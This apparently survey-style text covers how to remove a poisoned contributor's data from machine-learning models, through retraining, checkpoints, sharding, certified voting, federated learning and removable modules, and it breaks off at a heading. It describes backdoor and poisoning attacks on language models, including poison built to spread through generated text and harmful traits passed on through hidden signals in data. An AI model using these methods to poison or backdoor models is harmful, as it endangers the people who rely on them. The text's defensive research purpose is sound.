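Even with a fixed seed, "train without $D_i$" does not specify a single model. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, removed the same examples from a small language model's training run in three ways: by putting blanks in their places, by making the affected batches smaller, and by moving later examples up to fill the gaps. The three final models had different parameters. Any of the three methods is suitable for a defence against poisoning, because none trains on the removed data. A developer who wants an auditor to be able to reproduce the cleaned model exactly has to say which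 method they used.

The order of training stages can also affect how a model behaves. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in different orders. The models behaved differently when the researchers then tried to make them forget one of the datasets. A developer who wants the retrained model to differ from the old one only because of the missing data should therefore keep the stages in their original order.

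### Influence that survives the deletion

Retraining without contributor $i$'s data, $D_i$, produces the model that would have existed without the contributor only if they had no effect on everyone else's data, the labels or the training settings. Often they did. For example, if a developer used the poisoned model to write practice questions and added them to the training data, the provenance records may list the developer as the contributor of those questions, so deleting $D_i$ leaves them in place. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, called for systems that forget data together with its lineage, meaning everything computed from it.

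How much poison spreads through generated text depends on the attack. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, had poisoned language models answer ordinary prompts and found poison in fewer than 0.1% of the answers, because ordinary prompts rarely concern the attacker's subject. In the collections they checked, at most 0.24% of prompts did. But they also showed that an attacker can design poison to spread through generated text, and models trained on that text misbehaved about as often as the original poisoned model.

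Image generators can pass on a backdoor more easily. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), a poisoned generator puts the trigger into its pictures of one class even when given ordinary requests, and a classifier trained on those pictures learns the backdoor.

A model's text can pass its general attitudes to another model, even when the text has nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model had learned broadly harmful behaviour, about 10% of the second model's answers to neutral questions were harmful, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found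 in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that paraphrases can pass on a preference for an animal even when the text expresses dislike of that animal. Reading the generated data would not reveal the problem in either case.

Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when both models had started from the same base model or a closely matched one. Retraining from new random parameters should therefore give some protection, but repeating only the fine-tuning of the same base model would not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training only a small set of added parameters.

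Labels and filters cause a similar problem. If the developer trained a content filter on $D_i$, that filter may have let harmful examples from other contributors into the training data. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 10% of a toxicity filter's training data made it let through 89% of toxic prompts.

Training settings can also preserve a deleted example's influence, as *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) proves with a constructed dataset. In a version with four data points, the values are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 4, where the last is the attacker's. The developer wants to predict new points with a single number, and the setting determines whether that number is the average of the data or always 0. To choose the setting, the developer tests each option by predicting every point from the other three and adding up the squared errors. The total is 24.1 for the average and 16.2 for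 0, so the developer chooses 0. Without the attacker's point, the average would predict the remaining points perfectly, so the developer would choose it and answer −0.25. A developer who retrains without the point but keeps the old setting still answers 0.

Choosing between a few settings is probably the least dangerous of these routes for a backdoor, because the choice carries too little information to specify a trigger, though it can make the model less accurate. Generated examples can carry much more information.

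People can also carry the influence of deleted data into the data that remains. Chourasia and Shah (2022) show in *Forget Unlearning* that once users delete data in response to published models, the remaining records depend on the deleted ones, so even a model retrained from scratch may reveal something about the deleted records. A poisoned chatbot creates a similar dependence if its developer keeps the conversations for training, because every user's record then contains the chatbot's replies.

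To remove indirect influence, the developer needs provenance records of which model produced each generated example, label and filtering decision. The developer can then delete the examples that a poisoned model generated, relabel those it labelled and run a clean filter over the original pool. If the poisoned model was in wide use for months, this cleanup could affect far more data than $D_i$.

### Untraining and unlearning

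Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "unlearning" for two different goals. The first, which they call untraining, is to reverse the effect of a particular set of examples to forget, $S$, so the target is $A(D \setminus S)$. The second, which they call unlearning in a narrower sense, is to remove a behaviour or concept, even if $S$ contains only some examples of it. The target is then $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is the set of all training examples that show the behaviour.

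A model retrained without certain examples can still perform well on them. If a contributor labels a photograph of a cat "chair", a model may memorise the label and repeat it. A model trained without that photograph will probably answer "cat", because it has learned about cats from other pictures. For the same reason, it will probably still recognise the contributor's correctly labelled cats. Removing all of a contributor's data can therefore eliminate a falsehood found only there while preserving most of the knowledge it shares with the rest of the training data.

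Retraining without a contributor's data is untraining, but the developer wants to remove a behaviour, which is unlearning. Retraining removes the behaviour if $D_i$ contains all the examples that teach it. Triantafillou and colleagues class backdoor removal as unlearning because developers typically have only some of the poisoned examples. Provenance records can help developers trace those examples to a contributor and find everything else that contributor supplied. This helps much less if other contributors also supplied poisoned data, and *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that retraining performed poorly when researchers had identified 80% or less of the poisoned data.

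Retraining without an attacker's data removes that data's influence, but it may not remove the behaviour the data taught, even if there is only one attacker. Suppose the attacker submits 300 answers recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and an honest contributor submits 300 similar answers copied from an outdated leaflet. Either set is enough to teach the model the dose. The developer correctly identifies the attacker and retrains without their data. This succeeds completely as untraining, because the attacker's answers have no influence on the new model, but the model still recommends the dangerous dose because it was trained on the honest contributor's answers.

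More faithful retraining would not help here, and removing the honest contributor would also discard all their good answers. The developer would do better to search the remaining data for the wrong dose and correct it. If the attacker had instead taught the model to recommend the dose only after a secret trigger, the honest contributor would be very unlikely to have supplied the same trigger by accident. Removing a contributor therefore works better against behaviour that only an attacker would teach than against falsehoods that honest people also repeat.

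### The cost of one removal and of many

If training cost is proportional to the amount of data, and a full run costs $C$, retraining without a contributor who supplied a share $s$ of the data costs $(1-s)\,C$. Retraining without one of 1,000 equal contributors therefore costs 99.9% as much as the original run.

For the largest models, $C$ is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026 and reports that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost about 490 million dollars to train, according to the news brief *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. That figure is uncertain because Epoch AI had to rely largely on vague public statements by xAI.

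Training Grok 4 cost an estimated 490 million dollars. If 1,000 contributors had supplied equal shares of the data for such a run, retraining without one of them would cost only about half a million dollars less. The leave-one-out test requires retraining once for each contributor, which would cost about 490 billion dollars in total. The richest developers can afford a single retraining. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times the estimate for Grok 4.

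Retraining with the old settings avoids repeating the original experiments. At the three companies that Epoch AI compared, final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research and development computing. A developer who also wanted to choose the settings again, to remove the attacker's influence on them, might have to pay for many of those experiments a second time.

If the developer discovers one malicious contributor a month and retrains each time, the twelve runs in a year cost about 5.9 billion dollars. Retraining once for every three contributors reduces this to four runs and about 2 billion dollars, but some of the poison then stays in the model for up to two extra months.

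The delay matters for small models as well. In 2015, Cao and Yang reported that Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took more than a day to retrain after one polluted sample was removed, and the system remained vulnerable during that time. They rewrote the learning algorithm to use only a small number of sums computed from the data. They could then remove a sample by subtracting its terms from the sums, which took less than a second. This gives exactly the same result as retraining for simple models such as naive Bayes classifiers, which mostly count how often features occur. It does not work for ordinary neural-network training, where each update depends on the ones before it.

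### Losing the contributor's good data

An attacker may have supplied thousands of useful examples as cover, and retraining loses these too. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* bounds the damage for models whose loss function is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Let $F$ be the expected loss on new data, $F^*$ the lowest achievable value, $n$ the total number of training examples and $m$ the number removed. For the most damaging choice of $m$ examples, the expected excess loss after retraining satisfies

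$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|S| \le m}\big(F(A(D \setminus S)) - F^*\big)\Big] \le c\left(\frac{1}{n} + \Big(\frac{m}{n}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $c$ depends on the shape of the loss function. The $1/n$ term is the usual error from learning on a finite sample, and the other term comes from the removal. With a million examples, the two are equal when the developer removes 1,000. Removing 10,000 makes the second term 100 times the first, though at 0.0001 it may still be small in absolute terms.

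Because the second term grows with the square of the contributor's share of the data, removing a large contributor can harm the model much more than removing a small one. The term is 100 times larger for a contributor who supplied 10% of the data than for one who supplied 1%. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and an average over all new data can hide a serious drop in performance on one kind of case. A hospital that supplied nearly all the scans of a rare disease might account for only 0.1% of the data, yet a model retrained without those scans could stop recognising the disease.

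### Calling back the clients in federated learning

In federated learning, the server cannot retrain alone, because the clients hold the training examples. If the original training took 1,000 rounds with 50 clients in each, the server has to arrange another 50,000 sessions of local training. The clients do most of the computation, although all but one of them may have done nothing wrong.

Some clients will no longer be available. People replace their phones, hospitals leave research partnerships, and clients delete old data. The server can then only train a new model on the data the remaining clients hold now, which may be quite different from what they had before. Any attacker it has not identified also gets a second chance to send poisoned updates. These difficulties are a reason to rebuild the model from stored updates instead.

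### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, along with whatever else the algorithm needs to resume. If training first used an example from $D_i$ at step $\tau$, any checkpoint saved before that step is free of the contributor's direct influence. The developer can load the latest of these and repeat the remaining steps without $D_i$. This gives an exact retrained model, because the earlier steps would have been the same without $D_i$. If the run has $T$ steps and the checkpoint comes after step $c$, the developer repeats only a fraction $(T-c)/T$ of the run.

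If the poison arrived late, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the attack takes much less training than starting from scratch. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) trained simulated controllers for car chargers and solar panels, corrupted the labels from epoch 900 to epoch 949 (an epoch was 25 batches), and then deployed the poisoned model. Restarting from the checkpoint before the attack meant repeating 50 epochs with clean labels, instead of the 950 needed to reach the same point from scratch.

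If a contributor's data are scattered through the run, there is almost nothing to save. X calculates that when $m$ examples occur at random positions in a single pass through the data, even an ideally placed checkpoint requires the developer to repeat an expected fraction of about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

of the run. One example requires half the run on average, 20 examples about 95%, and 250 examples more than 99%. In a test on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, X removed a random 5% of the examples and had to start again from the beginning. The repeat took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. When the removed examples made up 1% of the data and all came late in the run of a smaller model, repeating 41% of the steps was enough.

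Checkpoints help little when training makes several shuffled passes over the data, because the first pass already includes every contributor. They are most useful when training has separate stages. If a contributor supplied only fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the model saved before fine-tuning and avoid repeating the expensive first stage.

To restart from a checkpoint, the developer must know when the contributor's data first entered training. The checkpoint must predate that data to be free of the contributor's influence, but going back further than necessary wastes computing time. Suppose the records show that an account's data first entered at step 60,000 of 100,000, but the same person had also posted poisoned comments on a website whose text was used in training at step 20,000. A model restarted from step 60,000 has already trained for 40,000 steps since the poison first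 entered. Leaving the person's data out of the remaining steps may weaken the backdoor but is not guaranteed to remove it.

Experiments on later checkpoints support this caution. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on a set of invented facts, then on ordinary web text, and then on the same facts again. An approximate removal method came close to the ideal model when it used checkpoints from before the first exposure, but did consistently worse with checkpoints from after it. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) goes back to a checkpoint that has already seen the data and trains from there on what remains. It then adds random noise to the parameters to mask the data's remaining influence, so its guarantee is only approximate.

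Recording when each example entered training takes little storage. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, X's log of which examples entered at which step took 4.1 megabytes, while a single checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes. But the developer has to keep the log during the original run, because it cannot be reconstructed afterwards, and can use it to date only the examples attributed to a contributor. If the developer suspects earlier data but cannot date them, the only checkpoint certain to be clean is the initial state, and starting from there means retraining in full.

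## Loading models already trained on parts of the data

A developer can make removal much faster by training models, or parts of models, without a given contributor's data before any attack is discovered. The developer can store a complete model trained without the data of each contributor who might need to be removed, train separate models on separate parts of the data, or give each contributor a detachable module inside a shared model.

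### A stored model for each contributor

With 20 contributors, the developer trains 20 extra models, leaving out a different contributor's data each time. If contributor 7 turns out to be an attacker, the developer loads the model trained without $D_7$, the same model that retraining from scratch would have produced. A developer who has run a leave-one-out test on every contributor has already trained these models and only needs to keep the files.

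If the contributors supplied equal amounts of data, each extra run takes 95% of the compute of a full one, so the whole set takes as much compute as 19 full runs. The set covers only one attacker. Being ready to remove any two contributors requires another 190 models, one for every pair, which take as much compute as 171 full runs. Being ready to remove any three requires another 1,140 models. Storage is a minor problem by comparison. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the 190 models would fit in 2.7 terabytes.

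The stored models also go out of date, so the developer has to train all of them further whenever new data arrive. This design therefore suits small models with a few large contributors, such as a phishing detector that learns from a handful of feeds.

### Separate models for separate shards

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a cheaper design, called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), so that people could withdraw their personal data from a model. It works as follows:

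1. Divide the training data into shards that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
3. To answer a query, run all the models and take a majority vote or average their predictions.
4. To remove data, retrain only the models whose shards contained it.

Training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so training ten models, each on a tenth of the data, takes about as long as training one model on everything. Retraining one of the ten takes about a tenth of that time. The other nine were not trained on the removed data, so they can stay as they are.

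SISA in its original form assigns individual examples to shards at random. This works well for deleting one record but badly for removing a contributor. If a contributor's 20 examples land at random in ten shards, the chance that a particular shard receives none of them is $0.9^{20}$, or 12.2%. In general, $q$ examples scattered over $G$ shards touch an average of

$$G\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)^{q}\right]$$

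shards, which is 8.8 in this case. The developer would have to retrain almost everything to remove 20 examples. If all 20 are in one shard, only one model needs retraining. *Machine Unlearning* puts the limit of usefulness at about three scattered deletions per shard, by which point the formula gives about 95% of the shards. A contributor with a few hundred examples would far exceed that limit for ten shards.

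The developer should therefore keep each contributor's data in a single shard, for example by using a hash of the account number to choose the shard. One drawback is that the shards become less alike. If only one contributor's data teach a skill, only one of the ten models will learn it, and the other nine will outvote that model.

The method of dividing the data must not depend on data that may later have to be removed. Alshabanah, Balasubramanian and Annavaram (2025), in *Meta-Learn to Unlearn*, describe this problem in systems that recommend films or products. Random shards split up each user's history, which makes recommendations worse. Earlier systems therefore grouped similar users, using similarity scores from a model trained on everyone's data, and trained an extra component to weigh the models' answers. Unless the developer redoes the grouping and retrains the extra component, both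 can still carry information about the removed data. Alshabanah and colleagues went back to random shards and a plain average of the models' answers, and changed the training method to recover some of the lost quality.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) identifies another gap. SISA's formal guarantee assumes that nobody chooses what to remove by looking at the published model. A developer who removes data after seeing the model fail breaks that assumption. Drawing the shards independently, so that they may overlap, restores the guarantee. The gap probably matters more for privacy than for poisoning, since even without this change no model in the system has trained on the removed data.

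### Slices and saved checkpoints

SISA shortens retraining further by dividing each shard into slices. The developer trains on the first slice and saves the model, then continues training on the first two slices together and saves it again, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard. To remove data from the third slice, the developer loads the model saved before that slice was added and repeats the training from there without the removed data.

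With four slices and equal numbers of passes at each stage, the stages process one, two, three and four slices of data, or ten units of work in total. Removing data from the first slice means repeating all ten units, from the second nine, from the third seven and from the fourth four. The average is 7.5 units, a saving of a quarter. Adding more slices helps only a little, because the expected cost with $R$ slices is a fraction

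$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

of retraining the shard, and so never falls below two thirds.

These averages assume that the removed data are equally likely to be in any slice. A developer can reduce retraining further by putting new or unvetted accounts in the last slice. With four slices, removing one of those accounts takes only 40% of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard. *Machine Unlearning* tested a similar idea with whole shards. It simulated users in three countries with different rates of deletion requests and grouped the data most likely to be deleted. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for uniform shards.

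### Accuracy lost by splitting the data

Each model learns from less data, which lowers accuracy, and combining the models' answers recovers only part of the loss. *Machine Unlearning* found that accuracy on simple tasks, such as recognising digits, fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, a single model was 76.15% accurate and the sharded models lost an average of 18.76 points. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered only 1.68 points. Slicing did not reduce accuracy as long as total training time stayed the same.

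Starting from a model already trained on other data considerably reduces the loss of accuracy from sharding. When the researchers trained a model on ImageNet and then fine-tuned a copy on each of ten shards of CIFAR-100, accuracy was only about four points lower than without sharding. The equivalent for a language model would be to train one base model and divide only the fine-tuning data. The base model must be trained without the suspect's data, because every fine-tuned copy inherits what it learned.

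### Outvoting attackers without identifying them

Separate models can also protect against an attacker whom nobody has identified. Suppose 20 models classify a road sign, 14 as "stop", four as "speed limit" and two as something else. If each contributor's data went into only one model, a malicious contributor controls at most one vote. At worst, that contributor can switch one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, from ten to eight.

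Let $n_y$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $n_z$ the number for the runner-up. After $m$ malicious contributors have done their worst, the leading answer has at least $n_y - m$ votes and the runner-up at most $n_z + m$. The leading answer still wins if

$$n_y - m > n_z + m, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad n_y - n_z > 2m$$

The lead in this example is 10, so four attackers cannot change the answer, but five could force a tie. If a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leading answer, a lead of exactly $2m$ is enough to preserve that answer.

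*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved this for individual training examples, using a hash of each example to choose its shard. The same proof works for contributors if the hash depends only on the account. An attacker must not be able to move other people's data between shards, and training must be repeatable, so that a shard without the attacker's data always produces the same model.

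The theorem also applies to models that may already be poisoned. If the winning answer on some input leads by more than $2m$ votes, then replacing or removing the data of any $m$ contributors would not change it. The vote count can therefore show that a small group of contributors did not decide a particular output.

The guarantee is that the answer will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. It also covers inputs with a trigger, and the developer does not need to know what the trigger looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that, for this to hold, the trigger must not be able to fool models trained on clean data.

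Using more shards gives more votes but makes each model weaker. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of images an attacker could add or delete before the share of test images with a correct and guaranteed classification fell to half.

| Training images | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changed images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
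| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 shards made the system less accurate and easier to attack, because the models no longer agreed by a wide margin. With 1,000 shards, the vote was wrong more than half the time even without an attack. If the developer divided the data by contributor and the models were equally good, the last column would count contributors instead of images. A limit of nine malicious contributors is much more useful than a limit of nine poisoned images, because each contributor could supply any number of poisoned images.

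*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. There may not be much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data, voting of this kind is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

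### Tolerating an attacker and removing one

Voting protects the model starting with the first query, before anyone suspects an attack, but the attacker's data remain in the system and keep using up part of the winning answer's lead. An attacker with accounts in half the shards could win the vote. Removal can work against any number of attackers, but the developer has to find them first.

If a contributor comes under suspicion, the developer can immediately stop counting the vote of the model trained on that contributor's shard, and retrain the model later. Until then, the system loses the honest data in that shard but uses none of the suspect's data. The votes may also help to find the attacker. The models that give the attacker's answer on an input with the trigger should mostly be the poisoned ones, which narrows the search to the contributors in their shards.

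### Voting in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can divide the clients into groups and have each group train its own model. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) did this with random groups that could overlap. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added a version that assigns each client to a single group by hashing its user ID, which gives the same $2m$ rule as before. They divided 1,000 clients, who held images of handwritten digits, into 500 groups. Even with 100 malicious clients, the system was guaranteed to classify at least 81% of the test images correctly. The clients need not do extra work, since each trains with only one group and a small group may need fewer rounds.

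Random groups work less well when clients' data differ greatly. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 clients who each had images of only two of the ten digits. A random group of about five clients often lacks images of some digits. The paper's method first collects one short training update from every client, sorts the clients into types by these updates, and builds groups with one client of each type.

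With 50 images per client and no attack, random groups were 89.7% accurate and mixed groups 90.2%. Grouping similar clients together gave only 26.7%, because no model had learned to tell all ten digits apart. Under attack, the mixed groups' guaranteed accuracy stayed above 80% with five malicious clients and above 60% with nine, compared with two and three for random groups. In simulated backdoor attacks, one to three malicious clients were enough to make an ordinary federated model do what the attacker wanted nearly 100% of the time.

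This guarantee has a weakness that hashing avoids. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can influence which type the server assigns it to by sending a misleading first update. Such an update might also change how the server sorts honest clients, but the $2m$ rule assumes fixed groups.

### One model per contributor

In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) train one model on each contributor's labelled data. Because this gives each model few labelled examples, it also learns from the other contributors' images with the labels removed. The other models may therefore be trained on an attacker's images containing the trigger, but never on their false labels. The models vote on the final prediction.

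These are the accuracies they report, in per cent, on ordinary images and on images under the backdoor attack:

| Dataset | Single model, ordinary | Single model, attacked | One model per contributor, ordinary | One model per contributor, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03 | 9.81 | 97.58 | 97.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.28 | 12.29 | 93.40 | 93.41 |
| Traffic signs | 93.50 | 0.48 | 98.06 | 97.59 |

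The attack barely affected the ensemble. On two datasets the ensemble was also more accurate than the single model on ordinary images. This is probably because learning from unlabelled images is a stronger training method, not because splitting the data helps.

Levine and Feizi tested a similar variant with a proven guarantee. With the CIFAR-10 labels divided into 1,000 shards, it was 89.02% accurate and withstood 392 false labels. The version that also divided the images was 44.52% accurate. The guarantee covers attacks that change only the labels, so it excludes methods such as Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, which alter correctly labelled images.

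Sharing the images also means that every model has used the suspect's, so a developer who wants no trace of them has to retrain all the models. The design is good at tolerating attackers who rely on false labels, but it does little to help remove their data.

### Merging shards in stages

*FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses shards to produce a single federated model, so that each query doesn't have to run many models. For example, 27 clients start in nine shards of three, and each shard trains its own model. The server then merges the shards three at a time into three shards of nine clients, which continue training, and finally merges these into one shard of 27. It saves the models at every stage.

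To remove a client, the server retrains the shard of three that contained it, then the shard of nine, then the final shard, and loads everything else from storage. If all the stages have the same number of rounds, removal takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 periods of client training instead of the original 81, counting the removed client in both totals, so it is about 2.1 times as fast as full retraining. Wen and colleagues prove a speed-up of at least half the number of stages when every shard trains for the same number of rounds. In their experiments, removal was 1.3 to 6.2 times faster than full retraining.

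The final stage still needs every remaining client to train again, so the method does not help if some of them are no longer available. FedShard also bases its choice of which shards to merge and how long to train them partly on the clients' updates, and it reuses these choices after a client is removed. A malicious client could therefore still have a small indirect influence on the new model. Because the result is a single model, honest clients cannot outvote an unidentified attacker.

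In *FederatedFactory* (2026), each client supplies a small model that generates artificial examples, and the server trains a classifier on the examples from all these models. To remove a client, the server deletes that client's generator and examples, then retrains the classifier on the remaining examples without contacting the clients again.

### Modules that the developer can leave out

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives each data owner a separate module. It is a mixture of experts, a type of network in which each layer contains several alternative parts, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, train it in four steps:

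1. The developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner builds a version with two experts, both copied from the public model. One stays frozen, along with the other shared parts of the network, while the second trains on the owner's data.
3. The owner also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that determines which tokens go to the new expert. Its starting value is the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
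4. The developer puts all the experts and router embeddings into one model, without any joint training.

Each owner trains a new expert alongside the same frozen public expert, so the new experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another. The combined model averaged 46.7 on 24 tasks with this coordinated training but only 38.8 without it, barely above the public model's 36.9.

The main experiment simulated seven data owners, with data such as news, computer code and mathematics. The combined model averaged 51.3 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Extra training of the router on public text raised the average to 52.4. In a smaller experiment with three owners, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on everyone's pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

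The developer can remove an owner without further training by deleting their expert and router embedding. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The loss could be much greater for a skill that depends on one owner. The public model scored 8.2 in mathematics and the full model 48.5, so removing the mathematics expert would probably lose most of that gain.

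Deleting a module does not remove what the shared model learned from public data, so if an attacker also poisoned the public text, every expert starts from a poisoned model. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) states the same limit for a related design, in which switching off a module removes only what that module added. The extra router training is a smaller problem. It adjusts all the router embeddings together while the attacker's module is present, so for strict removal the developer has to repeat that training without the module, or skip it and accept a slightly lower score.

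Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo to give data owners control over their data, and did not test it against poisoning. While a malicious module is in place, the other modules cannot outvote it as separate models could. The module's owner also trains its router embedding, and might be able to design one that sends the module far more text than it should receive.

Owners also take a risk, because the modules can reveal some of their data. The researchers extracted 1.6% of a sample of mathematics documents from a model trained directly on them, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that the starting value of the router embedding reveals the average of the owner's document summaries, and proposes mixing in public documents to hide it.

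### Storage and serving costs

The designs differ in where the burden of removing a contributor's data falls. The table compares them for 20 equal contributors and a model with 7 billion parameters. It counts only the parameters in use, not intermediate checkpoints. The figures for modules are based on experts the same size as FlexOlmo's.

| | Left-out models | Ten shards, two contributors in each | One module per contributor |
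|---|---|---|---|
| Training in advance | About 20 full runs | About one full run | One public run and 20 module runs |
| Storage | 294 GB | 140 GB | About 187 GB |
| Parameters used per token | 7 billion | 70 billion | About 20 billion |
| Removing one contributor | Load a stored model | Retrain on 5% of the data | Delete a module |
| Removing two contributors | Retrain in full, unless pairs are stored | Retrain on at most 10% of the data | Delete two modules |

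Saving a checkpoint after each of four slices would increase the storage for the shards to 560 gigabytes. At the cloud prices quoted in *Machine Unlearning*, about two to six cents per gigabyte per month, this would have cost roughly 13 to 32 dollars a month. Serving the models costs more, because every query has to go through all ten. The developer can use smaller models, but these are usually less accurate. Voting is also awkward for long written answers, since two models will rarely produce the same text.

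Modules need less computation to run because the router uses only a few experts at a time. A version of FlexOlmo with three experts still needed 2.5 times as much computation per query as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, though it scored 52.8 compared with 49.8 for the ordinary model after the same amount of training. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces the size and memory use of each expert by storing only a compressed difference from the public expert.

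*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares removable modules with separate models that each leave out some of the data. In a small-scale test, its modular model scored 0.95 on the kinds of data it kept, compared with 0.96 for the separate models, and needed one training run instead of one for each combination of data. The paper also found that experts perform poorly when they learn from a small fraction of the data without a shared core to build on. FlexOlmo has such a core, but even its smallest simulated owner had 9.9 billion tokens of text. Modules therefore suit organisations with large collections, such as hospitals and publishers. For thousands of crowdworkers with a few hundred examples each, shards that each hold all the data from many contributors are more practical.

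## Estimating the removal with metagradients

A developer who did not split the training data in advance can try to estimate the effect of removing a contributor without retraining. The estimate uses a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, in this case the weight given to each training example. The developer calculates how the output would change if the contributor's examples had slightly less weight, then extrapolates to a weight of zero.

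### Removal as a change of weights

Each of the $n$ training examples has a weight $w_j$ that multiplies its loss whenever it appears in training. Ordinary training sets all the weights to 1. Setting the weights of contributor $i$'s examples to 0 amounts to retraining without $D_i$ and leaving those examples' places in the batches empty.

Let $A(w)$ be the parameters that training produces with weights $w$, and let $\varphi$ be a measurement of the finished model, such as its loss on an input with a trigger. The measured output is then a function of the weights, $f(w) = \varphi(A(w))$. Near ordinary training, a straight line approximates this function, which gives the first-order estimate

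$$f(\text{without } D_i) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_{j \in D_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for a weight of 1 on every example. The estimate for a contributor is a plain sum over that contributor's examples. Once the developer has the $n$ derivatives for one output, the provenance records show which ones to add up for each account, so one calculation covers every contributor.

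*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters, the batch order and every other source of randomness, so $f$ has a single value for each set of data weights. The estimate then describes how this particular model would have turned out without the contributor's data, rather than how retrained models would behave on average.

### Predicting an output and updating the model

The effects of each example's weight on each parameter form a matrix $J$ with one row per parameter and one column per example. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a million examples, $J$ would have 7 quadrillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Two kinds of calculation each extract a useful part of it.

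A backward pass starts from one output and works from the last training step to the first. It gives the effect of each of the $n$ examples on that output, which lets the developer compare contributors, but it doesn't produce a cleaned model.

A forward pass starts from one contributor and follows training in its normal direction. It gives that contributor's effect on all the parameters, and subtracting this effect from the trained parameters is the actual model update. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the calculation carries a vector $\delta_t$ alongside the parameters $\theta_t$, starting from $\delta_0 = 0$:

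$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\Big(H_t\,\delta_t + \sum_{j \in D_i \cap B_t} \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t)\Big), \qquad \hat\theta = \theta_T - \delta_T$$

$B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$. The sum is the direct effect of the contributor's examples in that batch. $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss, and $H_t\,\delta_t$ accounts for how the contributor's effects at earlier steps changed what the model learned from everyone else's data.

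The forward pass goes through the whole training run, so it takes at least as much compute as retraining without the contributor, which would give the exact answer. It can save time only if the developer runs it for each contributor during the original training and stores the resulting vectors. For 20 contributors, the vectors take up as much space as 20 models. Unlike 20 stored models that each leave out one contributor, the vectors can be added together to estimate the effect of removing any two or three contributors.

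### A case small enough to check by hand

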